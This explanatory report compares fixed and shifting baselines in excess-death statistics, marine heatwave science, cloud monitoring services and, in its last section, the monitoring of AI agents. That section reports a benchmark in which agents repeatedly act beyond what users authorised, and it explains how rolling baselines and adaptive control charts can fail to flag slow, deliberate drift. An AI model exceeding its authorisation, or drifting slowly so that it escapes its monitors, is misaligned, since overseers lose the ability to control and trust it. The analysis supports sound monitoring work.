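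Until December 2023, the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID), a government body that reports on England, used a fixed baseline, comparing each week with what it expected based on data from 2015 to 2019. This kept the whole pandemic out of the baseline, but the data became less relevant each year as the population grew and aged.

In February 2024, ONS introduced a regression model that estimates expected deaths while accounting for age, sex, region, season and the trend in death rates. The model leaves a one-year gap between its data and the month being estimated, so the estimate for January 2024 uses data from February 2018 to January 2023. ONS explains that the gap stops a new health emergency from immediately raising the expected number, and gives statisticians time to decide how to treat it. The model also leaves out any month in which COVID-19 was the underlying cause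 of at least 15% of deaths. This rule removes six months (April and May 2020, and November 2020 to February 2021) and keeps the rest of the pandemic.

The change of method reduced the UK's estimated excess deaths for 2023 from 31,442 to 10,994. The Independent reported that the old method showed excess deaths in nine of the last ten weeks of that year, while the new one showed none in those weeks. However, the old method ignored the growth and ageing of the population, so the two methods differ in more than their baseline years.

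A fairer comparison comes from ONS (2024), in a discussion paper called *Options for refining the excess mortality methodology*. It ran the same model for 2023 with baselines of different lengths:

| Length of baseline | UK excess deaths in 2023 |
|---|---|
| 3 years | −17,932 |
| 4 years | −11,386 |
| 5 years (the official choice) | 10,994 |
| 6 years | 15,417 |
| 7 years | 14,880 |

Lengthening the baseline from three years to six changes the estimate by more than 33,000 deaths and reverses its sign. The most likely reason is that the baselines include different amounts of the pandemic. For December 2023, the three-year baseline runs from January 2020 to December 2022, so the model has no data on deaths in the years before the pandemic. The 95% confidence interval that ONS published for the five-year estimate, 8,719 to 13,269, does not account for uncertainty about how long the baseline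 should be.

The pandemic also affected the trend. Death rates were low in 2019 and higher from 2020 to 2022, and a model that fits a trend to this rise will project it forward. For the first 38 weeks of 2024, the model's expected number of deaths in England and Wales was 444,865, slightly more than the 444,099 deaths in the same weeks of 2020. The excess for those weeks of 2024 was therefore −32,114. ONS found this more plausible than it looks, because the age-adjusted death rate really was low, and the model had given a similar result for 2019, when the rate was about as low.

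According to the paper, high mortality in one period gets "baked into the expectation for the next period", so the model would not flag a gradual worsening of the population's health. As an alternative, ONS considered comparing each year with the level at the end of the baseline, without projecting the trend. It noted that projecting the trend shows whether deaths departed from it, while using the earlier level shows how much mortality has changed in a year.

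Suppose the death rate rises by 2% every year. A baseline that projects this trend forward never shows excess deaths. A baseline set at the previous year's rate shows a 2% excess every year, and one frozen ten years ago now shows a 22% excess. All three figures are correct, but only the last shows how far health has declined over the decade.

ONS considered neither of its two comparisons more correct, but it was reluctant to publish both, partly because people might choose the figure that suited their argument. It also saw little benefit in a longer baseline, which would dilute the pandemic years but keep them in the model for longer, and it did not want to choose the length by which results seemed plausible. In *Excess deaths*, Nafilyan (2025) confirmed that ONS would not pursue a longer baseline. The planned improvements included adjustments for public holidays, finer age groups and fuller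 estimates of uncertainty.

EuroMOMO, a network that monitors deaths in 27 European countries and regions, leaves much more data out of its baseline. According to its *Methods*, it excludes all of 2020, 2021 and 2022. From other years, it uses only weeks 16 to 25 in spring and 37 to 44 in autumn, when influenza and heatwaves are least likely to raise the number of deaths. Influenza deaths in an ordinary winter therefore mostly count as excess, even though they occur every year, whereas the ONS model's seasonal term includes a typical winter peak in the expected number.

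Excluding three years forces EuroMOMO to use older data. EuroMOMO's *Bulletin, Week 45, 2025* (2025) says that the baseline now includes data up to eight years old and will mix years from before and after the pandemic until 2028. Data from after the pandemic have had more influence since autumn 2025. If the pandemic left death rates permanently higher, part of that increase would count as excess deaths at first, then stop counting as newer years replaced older ones in the baseline. EuroMOMO warns that the changes to the baseline may affect its estimates.

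### When the sea is always in a heatwave

The pandemic years will eventually drop out of every five-year baseline, but ocean warming has no foreseeable end. A marine heatwave is a period of unusually warm water, most commonly defined as at least five days in a row with temperatures above the 90th percentile for that place and time of year. Scientists calculate the percentile from a reference period of about 30 years, often 1982 to 2011. They call this a fixed baseline because the reference period stays the same as new data arrive.

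By definition, about 10% of days in the reference period are above the 90th percentile. If temperatures follow a bell curve and the sea then warms by one standard deviation, 39% of days exceed that threshold. The share rises to 76% at two standard deviations and 96% at three. Researchers call this saturation. Marine heatwaves then become less frequent because separate events merge into a nearly continuous one.

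Amaya, Jacox and colleagues (2023), in *Marine heatwaves need clear definitions so coastal communities can adapt*, argued against the fixed baseline. A US government report had found that the Gulf of Maine spent more than 80% of 2021 in a marine heatwave. A fisheries manager might have expected a rapid series of short hot spells, but the figure did not show whether such spells had become more common or the water was warmer all the time. The distinction matters because a fleet can stop fishing during a short hot spell but may have to move to new grounds or catch other species if the warming is permanent. Amaya and colleagues also feared that people would stop paying attention if scientists described the sea as always extreme.

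"Marine heatwaves need clear definitions so coastal communities can adapt" proposes using "marine heatwave" only for temperatures that are extreme compared with a shifting baseline, which follows the recent climate. Temperatures above a fixed historical threshold would be called "total heat exposure". The paper compares the two with storm surges and sea level. A surge is a brief event on top of a slow rise, and the height of the water depends on both.

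A reply the same year, *Marine heatwaves definition duel heats up*, defended the fixed baseline. It argued that a shifting baseline could give the false impression that extreme temperatures and their effects will hardly change, and that it would artificially separate slow and fast warming, although marine life is exposed to both at once.

The arithmetic supports this concern. If a sea warms by 0.3°C a decade, roughly the rate in the Gulf of Maine, it stays about half a degree above the average of its previous 30 years. That gap is no larger after a century, when the sea has warmed by 3°C. The slow rise in the server's load went unflagged because of the same steady lag.

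*Baseline matters* (Smith, Sen Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested the baselines on thousands of artificial temperature series that warmed by 3°C over 200 years at an accelerating rate. With a shifting baseline, the share of heatwave days rose only from about 15% in 1931 to 20% in 2100. It was above 10% from the start because the previous 30 years are always cooler than the present. When the warming was first subtracted from the data (detrending), the share stayed at 10%. With a fixed baseline, it rose towards 100%.

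Records of damage to marine life fit the fixed baseline better. Smith and colleagues cite increases in coral bleaching, mass animal deaths, and losses of habitat-forming species such as kelp, but a baseline that removes the warming shows no comparable increase in heatwaves. This is good evidence that total heat matters to living things, but it does not show that every species responds to a fixed limit. Some corals suffer once the water reaches a particular temperature, whereas short-lived species such as market squid may be able to adapt to slow warming but not to a sudden hot spell. Smith and colleagues also point out that a community can appear to adapt because hardier species have replaced sensitive ones that died. A shifting baseline would then describe the new community accurately without showing what had been lost.

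Scientists can also reduce saturation by adding higher thresholds to a fixed baseline. A widely used scale sets them at two, three and four times the distance from the average to the 90th percentile. After two standard deviations of warming, 76% of days exceed the 90th percentile, 29% exceed the threshold at twice the distance and 3% exceed the one at three times. The highest thresholds still pick out rare events, and the baseline still shows the full warming. But even the highest thresholds saturate if the sea warms enough.

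### Choosing the baseline to fit the question

Smith's co-authors include researchers from both sides of the dispute. They still disagree about what to call a marine heatwave, and say so in the paper. They do agree that no single baseline suits every purpose, and recommend choosing one according to the question:

| Baseline | How it works | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The reference period never changes | Risk to species that adapt little; how far human-caused warming has made extremes more likely |
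| Shifting | The reference period moves forward with the data | Risk to species that adapt quickly; local causes of events that are unusual for today's climate |
| Detrended | Researchers subtract the long-term warming first | Separating the effect of average warming from changes in variability |
| Adaptation-adjusted | The threshold rises at the rate a species is thought to adapt | Risk to a species whose rate of adaptation is known or assumed |
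| Periodically updated | The reference period changes every ten years | Forecasts and decisions for the near future |

The baselines can give different figures for the same week. Suppose a sea has warmed by 0.3°C a decade for 40 years since the middle of its fixed reference period, and a hot spell now adds 1.5°C. The water is 2.7°C above the fixed baseline, 2.0°C above the average of the previous 30 years, and 1.5°C above the warming trend. A scientist needs the 1.5°C figure to find out what weather or currents caused the hot spell, while the 2.7°C figure is the one that matters for a coral that cannot adapt.

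An outbreak team needs to detect a sudden rise in cases while there is still time to act, so its baseline should follow the season and gradual changes in reporting. The baseline period should also end long enough before the present to exclude the current outbreak. The same baseline would be a poor way to find out whether an illness is more common than it was 20 years ago, which requires a fixed baseline to measure the total change since then.

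Some agencies need both a fixed and a shifting baseline. The World Meteorological Organization recommends updating the reference period every ten years (it is currently 1991 to 2020) and also reporting long-term changes against 1961 to 1990. Smith and colleagues suggest reporting results from a shifting or detrended baseline alongside those from a fixed one, to give decision-makers a best case and a worst case. ONS was reluctant to publish two figures that would both be called excess deaths. The US team behind the Gulf of Maine report avoided a similar problem by deciding that, from 2023, it would report both comparisons but use "marine heatwave" only for the one with a shifting baseline.

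## What do monitoring services for computer systems do by default?

Many companies rent a monitoring service instead of building their own detectors. If they keep the default settings, the supplier in effect decides how long a lasting fault stays flagged. Amazon CloudWatch monitors computers and software in the Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud. Datadog offers three algorithms for similar data, called basic, agile and robust. Elastic sells anomaly detection "jobs" that learn from data stored in its search engine, Elasticsearch. Microsoft Sentinel is a security service whose baselines describe how people and devices usually behave. The table summarises the four suppliers' documentation.

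| Service | History used | Renewal of the baseline | After a level shift | Can an operator exclude a period? | Can an operator restore an earlier model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudWatch | Up to two weeks | Continual checks, with retraining at no stated interval | Adapts within several hours | Yes | Not documented |
| Datadog basic | A rolling window of unstated length | Not stated | Adapts quickly | Not documented | Not documented |
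| Datadog agile | Up to six weeks | Not stated | Adapts quickly | Not documented | Not documented |
| Datadog robust | Up to six weeks | Not stated | Adapts slowly | Not documented | Not documented |
| Elastic | No fixed window; old parts of the model usually go after 30 days | Continuous | Resists at first, then tests for a sudden change | Yes | Yes, for ten days by default |
| Sentinel behaviour baselines | 5 to 180 days, depending on the behaviour | At every use | Not stated | Not documented | Not documented |
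| Sentinel machine-learning rules | Typically 7 to 21 days | Not stated | Not stated | Not documented | Not documented |

CloudWatch retrains its model when a metric evolves or changes suddenly, according to AWS's *Using CloudWatch anomaly detection*. In a support article, AWS says that CloudWatch switches to a model trained on the most recent data if that model performs better than the current one. AWS doesn't say how it measures performance. If it uses recent readings, the switch makes CloudWatch more likely to accept a lasting fault as normal, because the model that has learned the fault will predict those readings best.

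Datadog is the most explicit about the choice between adapting to a change and continuing to flag it. It recommends its agile algorithm for metrics that are expected to shift, and its robust algorithm for metrics in which a level shift is an anomaly. In its example of an anomaly lasting an hour, robust keeps its band of expected values in place. Basic and agile start to treat the anomaly as normal, and agile then flags the return to the old level. Agile's results also depend on the size of a metric's values. When Datadog added 1,000 to every reading of one metric, agile stopped flagging a level shift that robust still caught. Datadog acknowledged in a talk that robust may keep flagging an intended change "for a long time".

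Elastic's jobs learn from new data and then discard it. The more unlikely a reading is, the less it changes the model, which is a gentler form of the selective update rule. Elastic's *Troubleshooting and FAQ* explains that if the predictions stay badly wrong for a long time, the software tests whether the values have shifted, changed scale or moved in time. This is informed adaptation, so a fault that the test identifies as a sudden change enters the baseline quickly.

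### How long would one fault stay flagged?

Suppose a new release on the example server contains an out-of-date password for another machine. The server fails to log in to that machine once a minute, or 1,440 times a day, and the share of user requests that fail rises from 0.5% to 3%. Both figures stay there until someone corrects the password. CloudWatch, Datadog and Elastic could monitor the failed requests, and Sentinel the failed logins.

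| Service | How long the fault stays flagged | What the documentation leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| CloudWatch | Up to several hours | When retraining starts, and whether the size of the change matters |
| Datadog basic | Roughly an hour, judging by Datadog's example | The length of the rolling window |
| Datadog agile | Roughly an hour, judging by the same example | How much longer it takes with a daily or weekly pattern |
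| Datadog robust | More than an hour, and six weeks at most | Where in that range the alarms end |
| Elastic | About 12 hours, judging by Elastic's example | Whether current versions take as long |
| Sentinel rule for failed logins | Three weeks at most | The formula and the threshold |

The CloudWatch figure comes from an AWS support article about over-sensitive alarms. AWS calls the alarms during those hours "false alarms", assuming that the new level is harmless.

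Elastic's figure comes from an older article introducing its test for sudden changes, which was new in version 6.4. A code change on a website had caused a sudden rise in 404 errors, which a web server returns when a visitor asks for a page that doesn't exist. For about six hours, the new values had little effect on the model. It then began to treat them as a possible second pattern, and about six hours later it was predicting the higher level. Elastic presents this as an improvement on the previous version, which adapted slowly. Elastic doesn't say whether the errors were a fault, but a jump in 404 errors straight after a code change often means broken links.

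The six-week and three-week limits are the lengths of history the detectors use, but the alarms could end much sooner. Sentinel's rule compares the last day's failed logins with those of the previous 21 days. If it used a mean and standard deviation with a threshold of 3, it would flag this fault for three days. If it used the median and median absolute deviation, it would flag the fault for eleven days. Microsoft doesn't say which formula the rule uses.

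An operator's alarm settings can shorten these times further or prevent an alarm. In Datadog's standard configuration, an alarm requires every point in the last 30 minutes to be anomalous. An operator who wants fewer false alarms might lengthen that window to four hours. If the algorithm then accepts a fault as normal after one hour, nobody receives an alarm.

Datadog closes an alarm once the readings have been inside the band for long enough, and CloudWatch can notify staff when an alarm returns to "OK". Both happen whether someone has corrected the password or the band has moved up to 3%.

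### Memory leaks and stolen accounts

A memory leak, in which a program keeps taking memory without releasing it, makes memory use rise slowly instead of jumping. CloudWatch learns upward trends as well as levels, so its band of expected values may rise too. It also keeps the band for memory use between 0% and 100%. If the top of the band reaches 100%, no reading can exceed it, so an alarm for readings above the band can't go off even when the memory is full.

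Engineers sometimes control a memory leak by restarting the program on a schedule. If they restart it every Sunday, memory use follows a weekly pattern, climbing all week and dropping on Sunday. Datadog's "agile" and "robust" algorithms need at least three weeks of data to learn such a pattern, and would then probably predict the rise and fall accurately. The next alarm might come in the week after an engineer fixes the leak, because memory use would be lower than predicted.

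Sentinel's behaviour baselines are meant for problems such as a stolen account. Suppose an intruder signs in with one every day from a country where nobody else in the company works. Microsoft lists several separate checks on the country, each with its own history:

- Whether this user has connected from the country before looks back 90 days. It flags the first sign-in only, since every later one has a precedent.
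- Whether the country is uncommon for this user looks back ten days. After ten daily sign-ins, every day in that history includes the intruder. Microsoft doesn't say how rare a connection has to be to count as uncommon, so the flag may stop earlier.
- Whether the country is uncommon among the user's peers looks back 90 days. This flag could continue for as long as the intruder does, because the peers never connect from there.

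The comparison with peers therefore still flags the intruder's sign-ins after they have come to look normal against the user's own history. But Sentinel combines such checks into a single score from 0 to 10, and Microsoft doesn't publish how much each one contributes. The score might fall too low for an analyst to look at, even while the peer check still flags the country.

### Removing a fault from the baseline

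All four services learn from a fault unless someone intervenes, and the suppliers know this can distort a baseline. AWS's *Create a CloudWatch alarm based on anomaly detection* calls it "critical" to exclude outages, deployments and holidays from the training data. If a deployment changes the load permanently, excluding the hour of the deployment is not enough, because the days after it still enter the training data.

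An operator who discovers the password fault can exclude the whole period since it began from the model's training data. But AWS notes that CloudWatch can't use more than two weeks of data. If the fault has lasted ten days, only four days of normal data remain, too few to show a weekly pattern. After two weeks, none remain. The operator can also delete the model and have CloudWatch train a new one, but this only helps once the fault is repaired, because until then the new model would learn from the same faulty readings.

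Elastic is the only one of the four that documents a way to return to an earlier model. According to Elastic's *Run a job*, its software saves a snapshot of the model every three to four hours. It keeps every snapshot from the last day and one per day from before that, and deletes any that are more than ten days older than the newest. If nobody notices the password fault for twelve days, every remaining snapshot comes from after the release. An operator can prevent this by marking one snapshot for permanent storage as a frozen baseline.

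After restoring a snapshot, the operator can have the job analyse the later data again and skip the period of the fault by marking it as a calendar event, according to Elastic's *Reverting to a model snapshot*. During such events the job doesn't learn, but it also gives every reading an anomaly score of zero. If the fault is still going on and the operator sets the event to end next month, the fault won't affect the baseline, but the results won't show it as an anomaly during the event. In CloudWatch, an exclusion applies to training only, so the alarm should still compare readings from the excluded period with the band.

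Elastic's calendar events work best for disruptions that staff know about in advance, such as a planned outage or a sales day. The operator has to enter them before the job analyses the data, because Elastic doesn't correct earlier results. They therefore can't be used for an unexpected fault unless someone restores a snapshot first.

Sentinel rebuilds each behaviour baseline from the stored history, so it may have no saved model to restore. In that case, an intruder's sign-ins to a stolen account would stay in the history for up to 180 days after staff locked the intruder out. During that time, a second intruder using the same methods might look less unusual than the first. Operators can adjust the thresholds of the machine-learning rules, but they can only switch the behaviour anomalies on or off.

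### What tests and incidents show

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of how long any of these four services flags a lasting fault, or an incident report in which one of them learned a fault as normal. The closest published case is Elastic's example of 404 errors, which Elastic chose to show the software working well. Companies may rarely report such incidents because once the software treats a fault as normal, there is no alarm to investigate. Without tests, it is hard to say how often this matters in practice.

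In August 2026, Henshaw and Karmakar (2026), in *From Noise to Signal*, tested a similar service on security logs. They built a small network of virtual machines, including one for simulating attacks, and turned the resulting login records into 75 scenarios. By their own labels, 24 scenarios were normal and 51 were anomalous. They compared three kinds of detector:

- Wazuh, which raises alarms when events match written rules.
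- The anomaly detector in OpenSearch, which compares numerical data with a learned baseline.
- Three language models, which read a written description of each scenario.

OpenSearch missed 38 of the 51 anomalies, though it raised no false alarms. Wazuh missed 35, and the best language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, missed six. OpenSearch did badly on obvious anomalies as well as subtle ones. It caught 3 of the 20 that Henshaw and Karmakar considered borderline and 10 of the other 31.

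Henshaw and Karmakar also write that statistical baselines "may lose sensitivity when anomalous behaviour persists over time". This is the same effect as absorption, but they cite an earlier survey of concept drift for the claim and their experiment didn't test it. They didn't hold one behaviour constant and record whether its anomaly score fell, and they don't report how long OpenSearch had been learning before the scenarios began. The 38 misses could have other causes, such as measurements that didn't capture the suspicious behaviour or changes too small to flag. Henshaw and Karmakar suggest the second explanation.

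The comparison also doesn't show that a language model would solve the problem. OpenSearch received numbers, whereas the models received summaries such as "Multiple failed SSH login attempts followed by successful login from same IP". Someone had already picked out the relevant events and put them in order. The models' instructions also listed seven signs of suspicious activity, including repetitive sequences and very regular timing. Henshaw and Karmakar acknowledge that the experiment doesn't prove that the models' reasoning caused the better results.

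The models didn't learn from the scenarios, so a model that flags a description on the first day would probably flag the same description a month later, which could help with lasting faults. A simple, direct test for absorption would be to run the password fault for 30 days and record each detector's score every day. Repeating the experiment with a frozen baseline would separate absorption from other reasons a detector might not raise an alert.

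### Why companies also set fixed limits

A fixed limit keeps a fault flagged for as long as the readings exceed it. Many companies base such limits on service-level targets, which are targets for how well a service must work for its users. A company might require at least 99% of requests to succeed over any 30 days, and set an alarm for when more than 1% fail. The password fault, at 3%, would keep that alarm on until someone repaired it. It would also use up the month's allowance of failed requests in ten days, which helps staff judge how urgent the repair is.

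Learned baselines are still useful because many measurements have no obvious limit. Datadog's *Anomaly Monitors* gives the example of page views, which vary with the time of day and the day of the week. It is easier to set a limit for an error rate, because failed requests are a problem at any hour.

Fixed limits also avoid alarms caused by changes in the baseline itself. In *Anomaly Detection's band spikes, triggering false alarms*, a question on AWS's support forum, a user describes alarms that went off because the band had moved, although the database's capacity hadn't changed. The user switched to a fixed alarm to stop five messages a night, but didn't expect it to be adequate for periods of high load.

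Datadog suggests joining an anomaly alarm and a fixed limit with "and" when small values don't matter, so that staff hear only about readings that are both unusual and high. Under that rule, the alarm for the password fault stops as soon as the learned baseline adapts to it, even though 3% of requests are still failing. Staff will keep hearing about the fault only if the fixed limit can raise an alarm on its own.

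Even with both alarms, some faults can continue without an alert. If a different fault raised the failure rate from 0.5% to 0.9%, the rate would stay below the 1% limit. A learned baseline might flag the increase at first, but once it had adjusted to the new rate, neither alarm would show that nearly twice as many requests were failing as before.

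## What should an AI agent's behaviour be compared with?

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by running code, looking up records or sending messages. Companies use agents to answer customers and write software, and can monitor them with many of the detectors they use for servers. But an agent's baseline has to describe more than load, and it goes out of date sooner than a server's.

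### What the baseline describes

An agent has response times and error rates like any other software. In its 2026 guidance *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, AWS recommends also measuring the agent's behaviour, including how many reasoning steps it takes, which tools it chooses, how often it hands a task over to a person, how many tasks it completes, and how good its output is. The details depend on the job. AWS suggests counting outgoing emails for a customer-support agent, commands executed for a coding agent, and database queries for an agent that analyses data.

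Quality is probably the hardest of these to measure, because few real tasks come with a correct answer. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) suggests substitutes such as how often people correct the agent.

Some changes show up only in the sequence of an agent's actions. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) proposes twelve measures, one of which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of tool calls into another. If a support agent used to look up the order, check the refund policy and issue the refund, and now skips the policy check, the count is one. That deletion may still matter more than a large change in the length of the agent's replies.

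Rath combines the twelve measures into an index between 0 and 1, and counts an agent as drifting when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. The rate at which people have to step in makes up only a fifteenth of the index, so even if that measure fell from perfect stability to zero, the index would drop by less than 0.07, too little to raise an alarm by itself. The baseline is only 20 interactions, and an agent that hands over 20% of its tasks would usually hand over between one and seven in a sample of that size. Rath's results come from simulated workflows, so they don't show how quickly real agents change.

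### Why it keeps moving

Xie points out that a change can come from the model, the documents it searches, its tools, its users, or the policy on what it should refuse. The company running the agent may not know about all of these changes. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends 93% of support tickets to the right place on Monday but only 71% on Wednesday, because the supplier has updated the model without notice.

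A small setting can also have a large effect. On 4 March 2026, the AI company Anthropic changed the default effort of its coding agent, Claude Code, from high to medium, so that it spent less time reasoning. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, users soon said Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

Behaviour can change even when nobody updates the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code worked before it stopped or a user interrupted it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of these times rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic suggests that users were learning to trust the agent and giving it harder tasks, while the product was also improving. The median stayed between 40 and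 55 seconds, so a baseline built on it would have shown almost no change.

### Amazon's rolling baseline

AWS recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for each agent before looking for anomalies. After that, the baseline should roll forward weekly for an agent that developers are still changing, and monthly or less often for a stable one. AWS warns that a baseline frozen at deployment "will eventually flag every day as anomalous".

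AWS also recommends sending performance problems to automated investigation, changes in behaviour to a person for review, and possible security problems straight to the incident response team. It suggests showing deployments alongside anomalies so that staff can see whether a new model or setting came just before a change.

The rolling updates can miss a large change that happens slowly. Suppose a support agent handles 2,000 requests a week and hands over 20% of them to people for its first four weeks. The rate then falls by 0.4 percentage points every week. After 26 weeks of this decline, the rate is 9.6%, so people receive about 200 fewer requests a week than they did at first.

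If requests are independent, a weekly rate near 20% varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points. The table uses a threshold of three standard deviations and accounts for chance variation in the baseline too.

| Baseline | Gap in week 26 | Gap needed for an alarm | First alarm in a typical week |
|---|---|---|---|
| The week before | 0.4 points | 3.8 points | Never |
| The four weeks before | 1.0 points | 3.0 points | Never |
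| The first four weeks, frozen | 10.4 points | 3.0 points | Week 8 |

With a baseline of one week, a detector misses the total change whenever the weekly step is smaller than

$$3\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the handover rate and $n$ is the number of requests a week. More data would help, but the agent would need about 180,000 requests a week before a step of 0.4 points typically raised an alarm.

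The pace in this example is realistic. Anthropic reports that its staff's average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, or roughly 3% a week, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. That fall was therefore probably a good sign. A support agent's handovers might also fall because the agent is improving, or because it has started to settle complaints that only a person should. A rolling baseline would adjust to either decline without prompting anyone to check the cause.

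Yet AWS says that its approach catches gradual shifts, and its first example is a slowly rising rate of handovers. It also lists as a common mistake missing a drift that never crosses a fixed threshold but adds up to a significant change. A rolling baseline can catch such a drift only if the drift is fast compared with the length of the window. The recommended tool, CloudWatch, makes this harder because it trains on at most two weeks of data.

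AWS's warning about frozen baselines is also correct. If the detector compared the support agent with the original 20% every day, it would flag about 97% of days by week 26. The guidance includes dashboards that show behaviour over time, and anyone who looked at a six-month graph would notice that the rate had halved. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* adds a check on the bill to catch gradual rises that operational measurements don't show. That would help with an agent that slowly uses more computing, but a fall in handovers might hardly affect the bill.

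### Control charts for agents that learn

In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) tested fixed and adaptive baselines on a group of agents that learn from one another. They first had to turn written answers into something a control chart can track.

At every time step, they put the same $M$ questions to every agent. An embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, converts each answer into such a list. If an agent answers a question several times, they average the lists. The answers of one agent at one time then form a table of numbers $\bar X$ with a row for each question, and the distance between two such tables is

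$$D = \frac{1}{M}\,\lVert \bar X - \bar X' \rVert$$

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of all the squared differences. Helm and colleagues use these distances to draw a map with a point for every agent at every time, placing agents that answer alike close together. They then compare the whole group's positions at different times and draw a second map, with one point for each time. In their experiments this second map has a single dimension, so one number describes the state of the group and an ordinary control chart can follow it.

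The simulation had five agents and 50 questions. The answers to 40 questions never changed, while the answers to the other ten changed from time to time, as with a question about today's weather. Each agent started with a fifth of the answers and learned the rest by asking the others. Agents that never replaced an answer they already had were soon right on only about 20% of the changing questions, no better than chance. Agents that gave more weight to recent information did much better, so in this setting the agents had to keep learning in order to do their job.

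Helm and colleagues then monitored a group of agents that kept learning. The fixed chart's limits came from steps 100 to 300. As the agents learned, the group's number drifted below the lower limit and the chart raised repeated alarms, although nothing was wrong. The adaptive chart's limits came from the latest 200 steps, and the number mostly stayed within them.

The adaptive chart also comes to accept sudden changes as normal. Helm and colleagues prove, for independent readings, that after a lasting shift its alarm rate returns to the usual rate of false alarms once the window contains only readings taken since the shift. That takes 200 steps here, but with a threshold of three standard deviations, alarms about a clean jump would typically stop after about 20 steps because the new readings increase the spread within the window. Adaptive charts can also miss deliberate change if it is slow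 enough. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitoring method can ignore all legitimate learning and still catch every adversary.

These were simple agents that looked up answers in a database and all used the same model. Helm and colleagues also drew the maps after the simulation finished, using data from every time step. For live monitoring, they would have to fix the map in advance and place new answers on it.

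Both charts measure how much the agents' answers have changed, not whether the new answers are right. In the simulation, the correct answers were known, and accuracy on the 40 unchanging questions stayed nearly perfect while the fixed chart raised alarms. A company could also check its agents' answers against known correct ones to tell learning from deterioration.

### Tests that stay the same

One option is to compare the agent with its own earlier results on a fixed set of test tasks, repeated after every change. An agent can do the same task differently each time, so one run of each task proves little. Bhardwaj's software therefore runs each task many times and reports a pass, a fail, or, when there are too few runs to tell, an inconclusive result. It counts an update as a regression if the success rate falls by more than a set margin.

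Bhardwaj estimates that catching a drop of 10 percentage points takes about 100 runs per task, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the drop. That estimate applies to a fall from 90% to 80% when the old rate is known. Catching a fall from 60% to 50% would take about 210 runs. One check of 50 tasks, at 100 runs each, takes 5,000 runs, which would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for complex agents at $5 to $15 a run.

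Bhardwaj tested cheaper methods in 7,605 runs with five models and three kinds of task, at a total cost of $227. Stopping each test as soon as the evidence was strong enough cut the number of runs by 78%. Another method compares "fingerprints", short numerical summaries of how the agent worked, including its use of tools. Comparing them detected 86% of changes in a setting where pass-or-fail results detected none. But an agent can work differently and still do the task well, so someone has to judge whether a change in the fingerprint matters.

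Tests can also miss real problems, as Anthropic found in 2026. On 16 April the company added an instruction telling Claude Code to keep its final replies to 100 words unless a task needed more, and to write even less between tool calls. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. After users complained about quality, Anthropic ran broader evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop, and withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Detecting a drop that small takes many runs, about 950 for a fall from 90% to 87% by the same calculation as before.

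In another case, a programming error made Claude Code keep discarding its earlier reasoning, so it seemed forgetful and repeated itself. The error affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It got past code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

The old success rate is also a baseline, and it can fall through a series of small approved losses, just as the server's load can rise through approved releases. Comparing each update with the first approved version, as well as with the previous one, would reveal the total loss.

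### Limits on what the agent may do

A company can also compare an agent's actions with written rules. Suppose the support agent must hand over every refund request above $500. If it still does so after 26 weeks, the fall in handovers comes from other requests and may be harmless. If it has begun to handle one in ten of those refund requests itself, a reviewer who checked all 100 that arrive each week would find about ten violations in the first week.

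This also covers agents that have broken a rule since their first day, whose baselines would include the violations. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that this is a practical concern. It presents a benchmark of 648 scenarios for agents that use tools over several steps, and uses "drift" to mean going beyond what the user has authorised. A scenario qualified only if the agent overstepped in at least two of eight trial runs and made all the tool calls the task required in at least one. The benchmark therefore shows that agents can overstep repeatedly on tasks they are able to do, but not how often they overstep in ordinary work, because the selection left out scenarios in which they rarely overstepped.

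Some products already compare agents' behaviour with lists of known problems. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service that checks records of an agent's activity for patterns from a published list of security threats, such as tool misuse or privilege abuse. The service runs separately from the agent, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but an alert may come after the agent has acted.

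### Changes that someone has declared

Another option is to let the baseline move only when a deployment record explains the change. Sharif (2026) proposes a format for such records in *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)*. The software that runs an agent would issue a digitally signed message whenever someone changes the agent's code, model or another component. A sudden change in behaviour without a preceding signed message would raise an alarm. Bhardwaj's support agent would set off this alarm on Wednesday, because the supplier updated the model without telling anyone.

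Sharif would also keep two baselines for every agent, one for the last 24 hours and one for the last 90 days, and raise an alarm when they differ significantly. On the support agent, the 90-day average would lag the current handover rate by about 2.6 points, compared with 1 point for the four-week baseline. The larger gap makes the fall easier to see, but the 90-day baseline moves too, so the gap would never show the full 10.4 points. Sharif adds a comparison with similar agents.

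The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the body that sets internet standards. Sharif submitted the first version in April 2026 as an individual, and the August version contains no test results. Legitimate changes can also happen without a deployment to declare. The agents in Helm and colleagues' simulation, for example, learned continuously.

A record of a change doesn't show that the change was good. The three changes that made Claude Code worse were all deliberate releases by Anthropic, so a rule that accepted any declared change would have added them to the baseline. Records would still have helped trace the cause, because the changes affected different groups of users at different times and together looked like a general decline that was hard to tell from ordinary variation in complaints.

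Xie recommends a more cautious response to a detected change. The company may have to suspend any guarantee it established for the old behaviour, such as how often the agent is right when it reports high confidence, until someone retests that guarantee under the new conditions.

### Updates that have to pass a test first

An evaluation gate blocks an update unless it does well enough on a set of tests. After the problems with Claude Code, Anthropic said it would run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes the agent's standing instructions. Changes that might make the agent less capable will also go through a waiting period and reach users gradually. The broader evaluations caught a problem with the 100-word instruction that the original ones had missed, which is some evidence for this approach.

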